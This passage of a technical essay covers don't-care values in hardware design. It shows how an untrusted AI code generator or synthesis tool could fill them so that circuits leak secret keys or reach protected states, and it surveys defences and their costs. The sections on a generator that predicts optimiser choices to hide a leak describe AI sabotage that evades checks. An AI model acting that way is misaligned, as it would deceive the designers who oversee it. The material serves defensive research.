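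*Veritas* (2025) comes closest to this arrangement among published AI systems. The language model writes a logical formula in conjunctive normal form: clauses joined by AND, each containing conditions joined by OR. A deterministic program then translates the formula into hardware code in Verilog.

The formula is meant to encode the functional requirements precisely, but the same format can leave a value open. The earlier table with one open row, with *y* as its output, becomes

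(i2 OR NOT *y*) AND (NOT i1 OR NOT i2 OR *y*)

When i2 is 0, the first clause forces *y* to be 0. When both inputs are 1, the second clause forces *y* to be 1. When i1 is 0 and i2 is 1, both clauses are already true, so *y* can be either value. If the language model submitted formulas like this one, the translator would need a rule for choosing *y* when either value is allowed, and the translator could then serve as the trusted tool. The model could still add a clause that fixed *y* in those cases, so the owner would still need an independent list.

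### Leaving the untrusted tool no room

*Synthesis of trustable ICs using untrusted CAD tools* (Potkonjak, 2010) divides the work the other way round. Untrusted design software does the difficult synthesis, while very simple trusted tools, written by the designer, check its results and modify specifications. The main idea is to specify the design so that the untrusted software has no room to add malicious circuitry.

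Both arrangements keep the trusted part small and give the hard work to software that might be hostile, but they remove that software's freedom at different times. Potkonjak removes it before the untrusted software starts. If the filling rule is simple, an owner could do the same with the list of pairs by changing "open when control is 11" to "0000 when control is 11" and giving the generator the completed specification. An ordinary equivalence check would then enforce the value, and nobody would need a partial design.

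Filling afterwards is useful mainly when the best value depends on the design, for example when the owner wants a small circuit. It also lets the owner change the fill values without needing a new design from the generator. Under either approach, a gap that is missing from the list stays open.

### What AI design systems do now

Most current AI systems for hardware submit a complete design and let a checker accept or reject it. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes how researchers use formal equivalence checking to judge AI-written RTL. The checker returns either a proof or a counterexample, and the model revises its code.

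How much this leaves open depends on the reference. In 2025, Google's AI coding agent AlphaEvolve proposed a Verilog rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from a highly optimised circuit for matrix multiplication. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rewrite had to pass verification of its functional correctness, and that Google integrated it into an upcoming version of its AI chip, the TPU. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the agent had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. When an AI system rewrites a finished circuit, the old circuit already defines every output, so a strict comparison with it leaves none open. This is close to what Potkonjak wanted.

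Internal values can still be left unspecified. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents turn small pieces of a netlist back into readable RTL. The usual check covers every register value, even ones that can never occur, so it rejects some correct rewrites. For those, the system uses sequential equivalence checking, which compares behaviour over time. This accepts more correct rewrites, but it also lets the agent decide what the circuit would do in states it never normally reaches. If a proof fails, an agent can retry up to twice. If the retries also fail, the system keeps the original gates.

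*LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026) also relies on sequential equivalence checking. Four agents take turns trying to save power by stopping the clock to registers that don't need to update. Each agent has up to ten attempts. To be accepted, a change has to pass the equivalence check, reduce power, meet the timing target and add no more than 10% to the original area. None of these criteria concerns what the agent did with a don't-care value.

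New designs leave the generator more freedom. *FormalRTL* (2026) describes a system that writes RTL from software models and checks the RTL against them, for tasks of more than 1,000 lines. A software model defines the result of a calculation, but it usually has no clock and does not specify what the output wires should carry before the result is ready. Fern's Trojan in the cryptographic processor used that period.

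Of the three ways to enforce the list, an override would be the easiest to add to these systems, because the generator could keep submitting complete designs. The owner would add the trusted logic after the existing check and then rerun the check.

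## Can an honest tool choose an unsafe value?

An honest tool can choose an unsafe value, because it can follow its instructions perfectly and still reveal a secret. A synthesis tool optimizes a circuit for size, speed or power. Sometimes the best way to do that is to connect a don't-care value to a secret, and nothing in the tool's instructions rules that out.

### A wire or an AND gate

Suppose a module stores a secret bit, *s*, and a control bit, *v*, is 1 only after the user enters the correct password. When *v* is 1, the output must equal *s*. When *v* is 0, the specification leaves the output open, because the designer assumed that nobody would be reading it. There are four completions:

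| Output when *v* is 0 | Complete circuit | Logic needed | Reveals *s* when *v* is 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *v* AND *s* | one AND gate | no |
| 1 | (NOT *v*) OR *s* | one OR gate and an inverter | no |
| *s* | *s* | a wire | yes |
| NOT *s* | 1 if *v* and *s* match, otherwise 0 | one XNOR gate | yes |

All four pass a conformance check because they match the specification wherever it defines an output. A tool that minimizes area picks the wire, which lets someone who never learns the password read *s* at any time. Filling with 0 takes one AND gate, or 64 for a 64-bit secret.

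Synopsys's commercial tool has already made this choice. It produced the wire from Turpin's example with two open rows, which is the same table with i1 in place of *v* and i2 in place of *s*. Turpin was worried about a functional bug, but the wire would also have leaked i2 if i2 had been a secret.

How much the wire leaks depends on who can read the output, and when. Someone who can read it only while *v* is 0 learns all of *s* from the wire. Someone who can also read it while *v* is 1 gets *s* anyway, and learns nothing more from the wire unless *s* changes in between.

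The five-step defence doesn't catch this if the trusted tool fills by minimizing area. In step 3, the checker proves that the output equals *s* whenever *v* is 1. In step 5, it proves that the output equals the tool's chosen value, which is also *s*, whenever *v* is 0.

### Why the proofs miss the leak

A run is a record of a circuit's inputs, register contents and outputs at every clock tick. Many requirements apply to each run separately. For example, the requirement "a full queue never accepts a write" is violated only if a full queue accepts a write in some single run.

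The proof in Step 3 covers every value of the free inputs, *d*, so the filled design meets these requirements whatever values the trusted tool chooses. This would hold even if the tool were malicious.

Secrecy is different because a leak shows up only in a comparison of two runs that have the same public values but different secrets. In the example, an output of either 0 or 1 is acceptable by itself when *v* is 0. Goguen and Meseguer formalized this kind of secrecy in 1982 as noninterference, which requires that changing the secret never changes what the observer sees. Clarkson and Schneider later introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a system's whole set of runs.

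There are several ways to extend noninterference to a design with open values, and they give different answers for the example:

| Secrecy requirement | Does the open design meet it? | Does it survive filling? |
|---|---|---|
| Every output that is possible with one secret is also possible with any other | yes | not always |
| For any fixed *d*, every secret gives the same output | yes | yes, if the filling rule doesn't use the secret |
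| Every secret gives the same output, even if *d* differs between the runs | no | yes, for any design that meets it |

The requirement in the top row is the misleading one. While *v* is 0, the specification allows either output with either secret, so an observer who sees a 1 cannot infer the secret. But this uncertainty comes entirely from the open value. The wire allows only the runs in which the output matches *s*, so the observer can read the secret from the output.

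Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. Refining a specification makes it more definite by removing some of the runs it allowed. If every run met a requirement before, the remaining runs still do. But a secrecy requirement can depend on the runs that refinement removes.

The middle row is more useful. If the tool computes *d* from public values alone, two runs with the same public values get the same *d*, and so the same output. Fixed constants meet this requirement, but the wire doesn't because it computes *d* from *s*. The requirement also rules out the "XXXX XOR key" trick from the previous section, since the same four X's give different outputs for different keys. For designs with registers, the check has to treat the next value of every public register as an output, or the secret could become public one clock tick later.

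The bottom row is too strict for any open value that an observer can see, because it holds only if the value of *d* never affects the observed outputs.

Once the don't-care values are filled, the owner can test secrecy directly. A solver compares two copies of the filled design that have the same public values but different secrets, and looks for a difference in what the observer sees. For the wire, it finds one when *v* is 0 in both copies and *s* is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Fern's two-copy test varies the don't-care bit instead of the secret, so it finds bits that could carry information, whether or not a particular filling puts a secret in them.

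An owner who lets the tool optimise should therefore add a secrecy check after step 4, because the proofs in steps 3 and 5 cover only correctness.

### What the generator gains by leaving a value open

An independent list of open values stops the generator from writing a secret into an open row. But a generator that follows the list exactly may still get the secret into that row. It writes "if *v* is 1, output *s*; otherwise output X", and the optimiser reduces this to a wire from *s* to the output. No line of the submitted code looks suspicious, and an honest engineer might have written the same code.

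This works only if the generator can predict the optimiser's choices, which may not be very hard. A synthesis tool normally produces the same netlist from the same code, version and settings. Yosys is open source, so a generator that can run programs can try candidate designs on it before submitting one. The generator can also write the same care part in many ways and submit the version for which the tool picks the don't-care values that best suit the generator.

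The module with the secret key shows why the wording matters. The version described earlier, which inverts the data and then XORs the result with the key, reveals the key under the open setting, 11, to anyone who knows the data. Another expression also gives the right answer in all three specified rows:

output = data XOR (first bit OR (second bit AND key))

Under setting 11, this gives the inverted data without the key. It also uses an OR gate where the leaking version uses a second XOR gate, and XOR gates are usually larger than OR gates. A tool that found the smallest circuit would probably pick the safe version.

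Practical tools don't always find the smallest circuit, and they often work by improving the code they receive. If the generator writes the leaking expression inside a condition that outputs X for setting 11, the tool can save logic by dropping the condition, which restores the leak. The generator would have to learn whether a particular tool does this, which depends on the tool's methods. None of the published experiments on AI generators described so far tested whether a model can learn this.

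### Ordinary synthesis can open a path to a protected state

Most of the published evidence on honest tools concerns state machines. The rule that only listed states may enter a protected state can be checked on each run separately, because a single forbidden transition breaks it. Step 3 could therefore enforce the rule, but only if the specification includes it. Synthesis tools are not normally given such a rule.

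*Designing Trusted Embedded Systems from Finite State Machines* (Dunbar and Qu, 2014) gives a small example of a machine with three states, A, B and C. According to its specification, the machine can never return to A after leaving it, but the specification gives no next state for B when the input is 0 or for C when the input is 1.

Three states need a two-bit register, which has room for a fourth code. The synthesised circuit therefore has a fourth state, along with four transitions that are not in the specification. B goes to A on input 0, C goes to A on input 1, and the fourth state can go to A or C. Every state now has a path back to A, so if A gives access to something sensitive, ordinary inputs are enough to reach it.

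Dunbar and Qu call an implementation trusted if each state can reach exactly the same states as in the specification. The ordinary synthesis process can guarantee that the circuit matches the specified machine only if the specification defines every transition, the number of states is a power of two, and the register is as short as possible. Dunbar and Qu consider it unrealistic to expect the first two conditions to hold in practice.

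They then tested 24 standard benchmark machines. In most, every state can reach every other, so there was nothing to protect. To create protected states, they removed between one and nine transitions from each machine, leaving those next states unspecified. They synthesised the results with ABC, a public synthesis tool, and worked out the complete behaviour of each circuit.

In 20 of the 24 circuits, at least one protected state became reachable from a state that should not have been able to reach it. Dunbar (2015) reprints the full results in *Cybersecurity for Intellectual Property*, including those of a simulated attack. The attacker started in a random normal state and sent up to 100 random inputs to try to reach a protected state. Dunbar and Qu repeated this 10,000 times for each of up to five protected states per circuit.

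On average, 63% of the attempts succeeded, but the rate varied widely between circuits. It was above 95% in nine circuits and 0.05% in another. In one circuit with 13 exposed states, no attempt on the tested states succeeded. A path may exist but be very hard to find by guessing, though an attacker who has analysed the netlist doesn't need to guess.

The attack needed no faults or special equipment. The 20 out of 24 figure is how often one tool, given no information about which states mattered, filled a gap in a harmful way. It isn't an estimate of how many real controllers are unsafe, because the researchers made the gaps themselves.

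The defence can prevent this if its specification includes the access rule. If a normal state's next state is left open, at least one way of filling it in leads to the protected state, so the rule cannot be proved for every filling. The generator would then have to specify the next state, or the owner could let the tool fill it in and then prove the rule for the filled design.

Dunbar and Qu also simulated a malicious designer who deliberately filled one open transition with a path to a protected state. The ten versions they made of each circuit were 5.7% larger than the ordinary circuit on average, but the best version of each was 10% smaller on average. An owner who compared only circuit size would sometimes prefer the malicious version. Their simplest countermeasure, which specified every transition, increased the area by 90% on average.

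### Unused codes and injected faults

Unused register codes never occur in normal operation, so a synthesis tool can choose any next state for them. This becomes dangerous if an attacker can force the register into an unused code.

In *Security-Aware FSM Design Flow for Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities to Fault Attacks*, Nahiyan, Farahmandi and colleagues (2018) studied how this could happen in five controllers, one each for SHA-256, AES, RSA, a memory and a simple processor. SHA-256 computes a short fingerprint, called a digest, that other systems use to check whether a message is genuine. AES and RSA are encryption methods.

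The SHA-256 controller has seven states. It loads a message, processes it in blocks and then enters the Valid state, in which the module publishes the digest. Valid is a protected state, which the controller may enter only from the Block Next state. If an attacker gets the controller into Valid too early, the module publishes its starting values as if they were the finished digest. Every message then appears to have the same digest, which could defeat authentication.

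One version of this controller uses one-hot encoding, in which each state has its own register bit and exactly one bit is 1 at a time. Seven bits give 128 codes, 121 of them unused. After synthesis, one of the unused codes, 0000000, led to Valid.

An attacker could reach that code by disturbing the clock. New values reach the register's bits at slightly different times. If the clock ticks too early, bits with fast paths update while those with slow paths keep their old values. Suppose the controller is moving from Padding, 0010000, to Block Process, 0000100. If the old 1 disappears but the new 1 arrives too late, the register holds 0000000, and the controller can move to Valid next.

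Nahiyan and colleagues estimated the delays for the SHA-256 controller. With more than 2.25 nanoseconds between clock ticks, every bit updated in time. Between 2.05 and 2.25 nanoseconds, one bit failed to update, and between 1.70 and 2.05, two did. Lowering the supply voltage or heating the chip has a similar effect to shortening the time between ticks, so an attacker doesn't always need control of the clock.

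An attacker can reach these unused codes only by injecting faults, whereas ordinary inputs are enough to exploit the open transitions in Dunbar and Qu's experiment. The threat is realistic for a smart card or a stolen device, where the attacker physically controls the clock or power supply, but much less so for a server in a guarded building.

Nahiyan and colleagues proposed ways of assigning state codes that resist clock faults. These were enough for four of the five controllers. The processor's controller was still open to attack because of transitions that the synthesis tool had added from unused codes, so they recommended extra logic to guard its protected states. *SCFI*, by Nasahl, Unterguggenberger and colleagues, also describes a way to harden state machines against fault attacks.

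Farahmandi and Mishra, in *FSM Anomaly Detection using Formal Analysis*, examined eight circuits and found that synthesis had added transitions from unused codes in five of them. In a one-hot SHA controller, all 121 unused codes had a transition into the working part of the machine. A one-hot AES controller had none, so encoding style alone doesn't determine whether synthesis adds these transitions.

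They also report that Formality, Synopsys's equivalence checker, did not detect the problems. This is probably because the RTL left these next states unspecified, so the netlist conformed to it.

Their worked example is a password-checking controller with three states: start (01), password check (10) and protected operation (00). Code 11 is unused. The finished circuit contains two forbidden ways into the protected state. The synthesis tool added one, from code 11. The researchers added the other as a Trojan, by filling in an unspecified transition from the start state. Nothing in the netlist indicates which of the two was deliberate.

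According to Farahmandi and Mishra, synthesis tools tend to send unused state codes to the all-zero code, on the assumption that it is the reset or idle state. This is sensible unless the designer has given that code to a protected state. A generator with knowledge of this tendency and control over the state codes could easily predict where the tool would send the unused ones.

### What synthesis can undo

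A designer can specify a safe next state for every unused code in the RTL, but this may not be enough. In *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions*, Dai and Yavuz looked for don't-care transitions before and after synthesis. Their method first explores all input sequences from reset, up to a chosen number of clock cycles, and records every state the machine reaches. It then lets the state register hold any code, runs the circuit for one cycle, and lists every transition from an unreachable code into a reachable state.

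They applied it to 12 state machines, using both Yosys and Synopsys's Design Compiler for synthesis. Yosys increased the number of these transitions in two machines, and Design Compiler increased it in five. Both tools reduced it in two others. The table shows four of the machines:

| State machine | In the RTL | After Yosys | After Design Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key generation | 3 | 15 | 9 |
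| Audio compression | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Test-port controller | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| AES decryption | 55 | 54 | 40 |

The audio controller has six states and two unused codes. Its RTL explicitly sends both unused codes back to the idle state. After synthesis with either tool, each unused code could lead to any of the six states. The tools probably detected that the codes could never occur and treated their next states as don't-cares, even though the designer had specified them.

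In the test-port controller, the RTL uses all 16 codes of a four-bit register. But Design Compiler's netlist has only 14 reachable states, which frees two codes. Each of these two codes can lead to any of the 14 states, which accounts for the 28 new transitions.

The AES key generator is the most serious case. AES derives a series of round keys from its main key, and the generator's controller runs through five states, numbered 0 to 4, to produce each one. Dai and Yavuz treated state 4 as protected because the round key is completed there and depends on the work done in states 1, 2 and 3. The RTL sends the unused codes 5, 6 and 7 to state 0, so the controller must still go through every state. In the Yosys netlist, all three codes can go straight to state 4. In the Design Compiler netlist, they can go to state 2, which skips part of the work.

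An attacker who reached state 4 early might obtain a weaker round key and use it to recover the main key. Dai and Yavuz did not test whether that would work. They found that neither tool added transitions between the controller's normal states, so this attack again requires an injected fault.

Filling every X before synthesis therefore doesn't determine what the circuit does in unused codes. The later equivalence check has to compare the netlist with the filled RTL for every possible register value, including those that should never occur. The Yosys netlist would pass a check limited to reachable states. The owner could also search the netlist for forbidden transitions, as Dai and Yavuz did.

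They also tested their method on Trojans, building versions of the audio controller and a serial-port transmitter in which a transition from an unused code triggered malicious behaviour. The method detected every Trojan and raised no false alarms on clean designs. But it detects only changes in registers and outputs, so it could miss a Trojan that leaks information through power consumption.

Searching a netlist also takes much longer than searching RTL. For the audio controller, finding the transitions took less than a minute in the RTL, about an hour in the Yosys netlist and more than five hours in the Design Compiler netlist. Dai and Yavuz analysed individual blocks and say the method would need improvement before it could handle a whole chip.

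## Which filling rule is best, and what does it cost?

The best filling rule depends on what the open value controls. A fixed constant is the best default for outputs and control signals, and a safe state named by the owner is best for open next states. Choosing values to minimize the circuit is acceptable only for bits that can't affect anything an observer sees. A random value helps if the generator may have prepared for a particular constant, but it is a poor choice for next states.

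| Filling rule | Can the value copy a secret? | Cost in logic | Can the generator predict it? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed constant | no | usually small | yes | reveals when the open condition holds |
| Smallest circuit | yes | lowest | often | may connect a secret to an output |
| Random value, with a seed drawn after submission | no | probably a little more than a constant | no | may lead to a protected state |
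| Designated safe state | no | can be high in small controllers | yes | someone has to know which state is safe |

### Fixed constants

A constant can't copy a secret, because it is the same whatever the secret is. But an observer who sees the constant may learn that the open condition holds, which matters if the condition depends on a secret.

Suppose a lock compares a typed four-digit code with the stored one, a digit at a time. Its status output must be 1 while every digit so far is right. After a wrong digit, the specification allows either output value, because the lock will reject the code anyway. If the trusted tool fills in 0, the output drops at the first wrong digit, so an attacker can find the digits one by one, in at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. Filling in 1 reveals nothing, because the output is always 1. The secrecy check on two copies of the filled design would catch the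 0 fill, since two locks with different stored codes would respond differently to the same digits.

The right constant also depends on what the signal does. Many designs contain active-low signals, which switch something on when they are 0. lowRISC tells designers to mark them with the suffix "_n". A tool that filled every X with 0 would switch all of them on. To avoid this, the owner can add each signal's inactive value to the list of open values.

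A constant on an internal signal doesn't guarantee a constant at the output. If the tool puts a 0 in the don't-care bit that controls register writes in Fern's cryptographic processor, the registers keep their old contents, and the output coordinate may show an intermediate result that depends on the key. An override at the output would hide that result.

Constants can also leak information through power consumption. When a register changes from a secret to all zeros, the number of bits that flip equals the number of 1s in the secret, and the chip's power draw roughly indicates that number. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines*, written for an open-source security chip, therefore recommend overwriting secrets with pseudo-random values that the chip generates as it runs. A constant chosen before manufacture can't provide this protection, even if the tool picked it at random.

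### The smallest circuit

An optimiser that fills each X with whatever saves the most logic adds no overhead, but it may use a wire that passes a secret through instead of an AND gate that would block it.

If the secrecy check finds such a leak, the owner can replace the bits that cause it with constants and run the optimiser again. Each round sets at least one more bit to a constant, so the process ends, at worst with every open bit constant. This is slower than choosing constants at the start, and each new run of the optimiser may create a leak somewhere else.

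### Random values

Random filling helps against a generator that has planned for a known constant. If the tool always fills with 0, a generator that chooses the state codes can assign 000 to a protected state. It can't prepare this way if the owner draws the random seed after the generator has submitted the design. The owner should record the seed so that others can repeat the filling.

The setundef command from YosysHQ can fill values this way, by randomly replacing each X bit in the code with a fixed 0 or 1 before synthesis. The four X's in Fern's open row become one four-bit constant that applies to all 256 combinations of data and key. The row then has 16 possible fillings instead of 2^1024, and none of them depends on the key.

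The command's random-number routine has only 32 bits of internal state, according to the source code published by YosysHQ. It can therefore fill a design in at most about four billion different ways, however many X's the design contains. That is still far too many for a generator to guess the right one in advance.

A badly chosen seed is a bigger risk. The command reads the seed with a standard C function that stops at the first non-digit character, so it reads a hexadecimal seed such as 3fa9 as 3, and any seed that starts with a letter as 0. A generator could easily prepare for a seed of 0.

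Random values are dangerous as next states. If one of eight state codes is protected, a random three-bit next state leads there one time in eight, and the risk grows with the number of open entries. The five-state controller described earlier has six open next-state entries for its leftover codes. If each entry gets its own random value, the chance that at least one leads to the protected state is

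1 − (7/8)^6 ≈ 55%

If the RTL covers all six entries with a single default line, setundef draws one value for all of them, and the chance falls back to one in eight. The generator writes the RTL, so it controls the number of draws.

The owner could search the filled design for forbidden transitions and draw another seed if the search finds one. But an owner who can recognise a forbidden transition usually knows enough to name a safe state directly.

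### A designated safe state

Hardware security guidance favours safe defaults. Mondoo's *CWE 1245*, which reproduces an entry from a public catalogue of security weaknesses, warns that an attacker may exploit a state machine whose unused states are don't-cares. It advises designers to handle every unused state and default to a secure one. OpenTitan gives similar advice for every case and if statement, and recommends that a design start with the lowest privilege and add more only after approval.

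OpenTitan's designers have applied this to several blocks. In *added support for life cycle escalation*, Tempelmeier describes giving every state machine in a group of cryptographic blocks a dedicated error state, which the machine enters after a local fault or a chip-wide alarm. In *Continued security hardening*, Chen describes a change to the key management block. If a fault occurs during an operation, the block enters a "Disabled" state and overwrites its key material with random data. Any later operation also uses random data, so its results are useless to an attacker.

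Someone who understands the controller has to choose the safe state. If a fault sends the controller back to idle, an attacker can try again immediately. An error state that lasts until the next reset prevents this, but it lets an attacker who can cause a single fault stop the chip from working. That may be acceptable for a payment card, but it would be dangerous in a car's brakes.

The synthesis tool may also remove the transitions to the safe state, as happened to the audio controller that Dai and Yavuz tested. OpenTitan warns that synthesis can remove logic that looks redundant but is necessary for security. It recommends marking such logic so that the tool does not change it, and storing a controller's state in a special register component.

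### Finding the bits that matter

An owner can keep most of the savings from don't-care values by fixing only the bits that could carry information. For each bit, Fern's sorting method uses an equivalence checker to compare the circuit with that bit set to 0 against the circuit with it set to 1.

Following a large circuit through many clock cycles would take too long, so the method examines a single cycle. The checker may start both copies with any register contents, as long as they are the same in each. It then compares the outputs and the registers' next values. If these always match, the copies can't diverge in a later cycle either, so the bit is safe. This causes some false alarms, because a difference in a register may never reach an observer.

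All the other open bits become free inputs shared by both copies, because one open bit can mask the effect of another. Suppose an output is the AND of two open bits. If the checker held the second bit at 0, the first would appear harmless. But an attacker could set both to the same key bit, and the output would reveal it. With the second bit free, the checker finds the case where it is 1 and flags the first. Leaving the other bits free also lets an optimiser fill all the safe bits at once, in any way, without changing the circuit's behaviour.

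Allowing any register contents causes more false alarms, because some of those contents never occur. In the module with the counter, the method at first flags five of the six open bits. Four of these alarms are false, because they require the counter to hold 5, which it never does. Fern removes them with a function *L* that is 1 for register contents that can't occur. The checker then looks for a solution to

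(the copies differ) AND (NOT *L*)

which leaves only the bit that can carry information. If *L* misses some unreachable states, the method flags a few harmless bits. If *L* wrongly excludes a state that can occur, the method may declare a dangerous bit safe. Any approximation therefore has to treat too many states as reachable, never too few.

### What fixing them costs

Fern applied the method to the 538 open bits in the cryptographic processor. Each bit took a few minutes, so the whole analysis would take about a day on one machine. The results were:

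| Class | Bits |
|---|---|
| Definitely dangerous | 35 |
| Possibly dangerous | 272 |
| Definitely safe | 231 |

The 35 definitely dangerous bits apply in states the controller uses in normal operation. The middle class exists because the processor has more than 11,000 bits of state, and Fern's tools could not determine exactly which combinations are reachable.

She then replaced the X's with 0s, synthesised the design with Synopsys's Design Compiler and measured the increase in area. Of the open bits, 305 are in the ecsmul module, mostly in control signals, and the other 233 are in quadblk.

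| Bits replaced with 0 | Area increase in ecsmul | Area increase in quadblk |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely dangerous | 0.04% | no bits in this class |
| Definitely and possibly dangerous | 1.80% | 3.87% |
| All open bits | 8.00% | 3.87% |

The true cost of preventing leaks may be close to that in the top row. Of the 272 possibly dangerous bits, 39 are in ecsmul and apply only when the controller's state number is above 38, the highest it uses. Spyglass, a commercial tool that analyses RTL, confirmed that the controller never reaches the lines of code containing these X's. The other 233 are in quadblk, where Fern explains that an enable signal should keep them from having any effect while the calculation is running. She suggests that a formal tool could prove this but didn't report such a proof, so they stayed in the middle class.

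The risk of fault attacks can justify a higher overhead. The 39 bits include the six-bit next state for every unused code of the state register. That register has 64 codes and the controller uses 39, leaving 25 that a fault could reach. Fern's method considers only normal operation, so it treats these bits as safe once the states are known to be unreachable. An owner who expects fault attacks should give these bits fixed values too, which raises the overhead in ecsmul from 0.04% to 1.80%.

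Fern's figures come from one design, one synthesis tool and one constant, and they date from 2016. Fixing other circuits can add much more overhead, as the 90% average increase in Dunbar and Qu's benchmark machines shows. Those were small state machines made up largely of next-state logic, whereas the processor also contains large arithmetic units. Given these two results, an owner should probably measure the overhead for each kind of block instead of relying on a single percentage.

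### Banning don't-care values

The lowRISC ban on don't-care X's, which OpenTitan follows, applies to the design but not to its tests. lowRISC's *SystemVerilog Coding Style Guide for Design Verification* requires the part of a test that drives a bus to put X's on it whenever there is no valid transfer. If the design wrongly uses an idle value, the X can spread through the simulation and expose the mistake.

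Within the design, lowRISC replaces X's with defined values and assertions. For example, a register address may be meaningless when nothing is writing to a register. The designer gives it an ordinary value and adds an assertion that nothing acts on the address unless a write is under way. Module outputs also need an assertion that they are never X in simulation, except those that may have no known value when the simulation starts, such as the outputs of queues and memories.

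Designers can still save some logic by choosing the constants carefully. One of the guide's examples selects one of four 8-bit values according to an operating mode and a key length. For invalid combinations, repeating one of the four valid values needs less logic than outputting 00. But it also makes an invalid result look like a valid one, so the guide adds an assertion that the invalid combinations never occur.

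Code can produce an X without containing the letter X, so enforcing the ban takes more than a text search. If a four-bit number selects an entry from a 12-entry array, four of its 16 possible values have no matching entry, and the simulator returns X for them. The guide tells designers to extend the array to 16 entries or handle the extra values separately. According to OpenTitan's *style guides* page, automatic checks enforce as many of the coding rules as possible, and human reviewers are responsible for the rest.

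lowRISC gives no measurements of how much logic don't-cares save. Fern's results support the ban for designs that can afford an area increase of up to 8% in some modules.

A ban on X's leaves the generator to choose every don't-care value itself. When the generator is untrusted, the ban works only if the owner's specification already fixes those values or trusted logic overrides the generator's choices.

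### What the owner has to trust

The filling rule determines how much software the owner has to trust. If a small program replaces every X with a constant before synthesis, the RTL specifies every value. An ordinary equivalence check then rejects any netlist that behaves differently, whether because of a bug or an attack. This holds even if the synthesis tool is large, secret or malicious.

If the synthesis tool fills the X's itself, the owner has to trust its choices or test them separately for leaks and forbidden transitions.

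The setundef command shows how small a filling program can be. In June 2026, its source file had 586 lines, and about 25 of them picked each value. The command runs inside Yosys, though, and depends on Yosys to read the Verilog correctly, so the owner has to trust that code too. The owner also has to choose the right options, because by default the command replaces only X's that appear as constants. Unconnected wires, like the "load" input in Sutherland's program counter, and the starting values of registers each need a separate option.

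Even this small command has had bugs. In November 2024, YosysHQ fixed an error in how it set the bits of a module's parameters. Another bug, since fixed, affected unconnected wires. The command gave them a constant but left an old starting value in place, and the contradiction caused errors in later steps. The owner should therefore check that no X remains in the filled design and that everything already specified before filling is unchanged.

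Two people can also easily check the command by running it on separate computers with the same seed and comparing the results. Writing a second filling program independently would help find bugs in the original, and would be a short task if the rule fills in a fixed constant.

Repeating synthesis is less informative. If the same version of a tool gives different netlists on two computers, someone may have tampered with one of them, but matching netlists could still contain the same bug or Trojan. A different synthesis tool would normally produce a different netlist from the same RTL, so the owner would still need an equivalence check to compare them.

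Yosys can also find registers whose undefined starting value has no effect on observable behaviour and fill in only those values, using an option of the command described in YosysHQ's *formalff*. These values resemble Fern's "definitely safe" class, but the option covers only starting values.

### Bugs in synthesis tools

Synthesis tools make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools* (2020), Herklotz and Wickerson tested tools for reprogrammable chips on randomly generated Verilog and found that some netlists did not match the original code. They kept undefined values out of their test programs because, with such values, a difference between the code and the netlist might be legitimate. The defence fills X's before synthesis for the same reason.

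Translation validation means checking a tool's output each time it runs instead of proving that the tool is always correct. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (2026) applies it to software that converts RTL into a C++ model. It cites a 2026 report of a bug that made Verilator, a program that translates Verilog into C++, drop some of the modules inside a design.

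Automatic checks are especially useful because netlists are too large to inspect by hand. In the project described in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), AI agents wrote 22,679 lines of Verilog for a modest chip design, and the design software generated another 294,232 lines of netlists. The project reports separately what it has verified at each step, from application software to finished layout.

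### Verified synthesis

A verified synthesis tool comes with a computer-checked proof that its output always matches its input. The owner has to trust the program that checks the proof, but no longer needs a separate equivalence check for the steps the proof covers.

*Lutsig* (Lööw, 2021) describes a verified compiler for Verilog. If engineers prove that their Verilog has some property, the compiler's proof carries that property over to the netlist. Lutsig accepts only a small subset of Verilog and produces netlists for reprogrammable chips. Its main synthesis algorithm is verified once and for all, but it uses translation validation for the step that fits the logic to the chip's building blocks. The proof does not cover place-and-route.

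Verified synthesis is easiest when the source language leaves no choices to the compiler. *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis* (2013) describes Fe-Si, an earlier hardware language with a verified compiler. In Bluespec, the language it started from, a designer writes rules and the compiler decides which run in each clock cycle. Fe-Si is roughly Bluespec without that freedom. Verilog can't be simplified as neatly, because engineers rely on features that make sense only as descriptions of hardware. Lööw (2022), in *Reconciling Verified-Circuit Development and Verilog Development*, examines how such features can fit into a verified process.

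A verified synthesis tool isn't necessarily a safe way to fill don't-care values, because a proof of correctness doesn't rule out a leak. The owner would have to extend the proof to cover secrecy, or fill the values before synthesis.

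## How much freedom does the generator lose?

If the trusted tool fills every don't-care value with a constant chosen in advance, the generator loses all its freedom over what the circuit does in those cases. It keeps some freedom over which gates the netlist contains, because synthesis tools often turn two descriptions of the same function into different circuits. An owner can estimate both kinds of freedom in bits.

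### Counting the choices

Each open bit in a truth table is one bit of choice, so the open row in Fern's module with the secret key offers 1,024 bits. The count falls sharply if the filling may not depend on both the data and the key:

| Who fills the four X's | What the filling may depend on | Generator's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | data and key | 1,024 bits |
| Generator | data only | 64 bits |
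| Generator | nothing (constants) | 4 bits |
| Trusted tool, with a fixed constant | nothing | 0 bits |

The generator's freedom in a row of the truth table, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable output values. If three of the four values of a two-bit output are acceptable, the row allows log2 3, or about 1.6 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four are. The total for a table is the sum of these logarithms over all its rows. Residual freedom is the part of the choice of outputs that still depends on the generator after the synthesis tool fills in the don't-care values.

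The total grows quickly with the width of the signals. An open case with a 32-bit input and a 32-bit output has about 137 billion open bits. No generator could use them all, because it has to write its choices down, and a file of 10,000 eight-bit characters can encode at most 80,000 bits of choices.

Giving the generator more bits to choose doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous. A single bit is enough to choose between a completion that outputs 0000 and one that leaks the key, while the 231 don't-care bits that Fern classed as definitely safe in the cryptographic processor are harmless whatever their values. The count by itself rules out a leak chosen by the generator only when it is zero, because the generator then had no choice to make.

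### Four conditions

The generator has no residual freedom if four conditions hold:

1. The list of open values comes from an independent specification.
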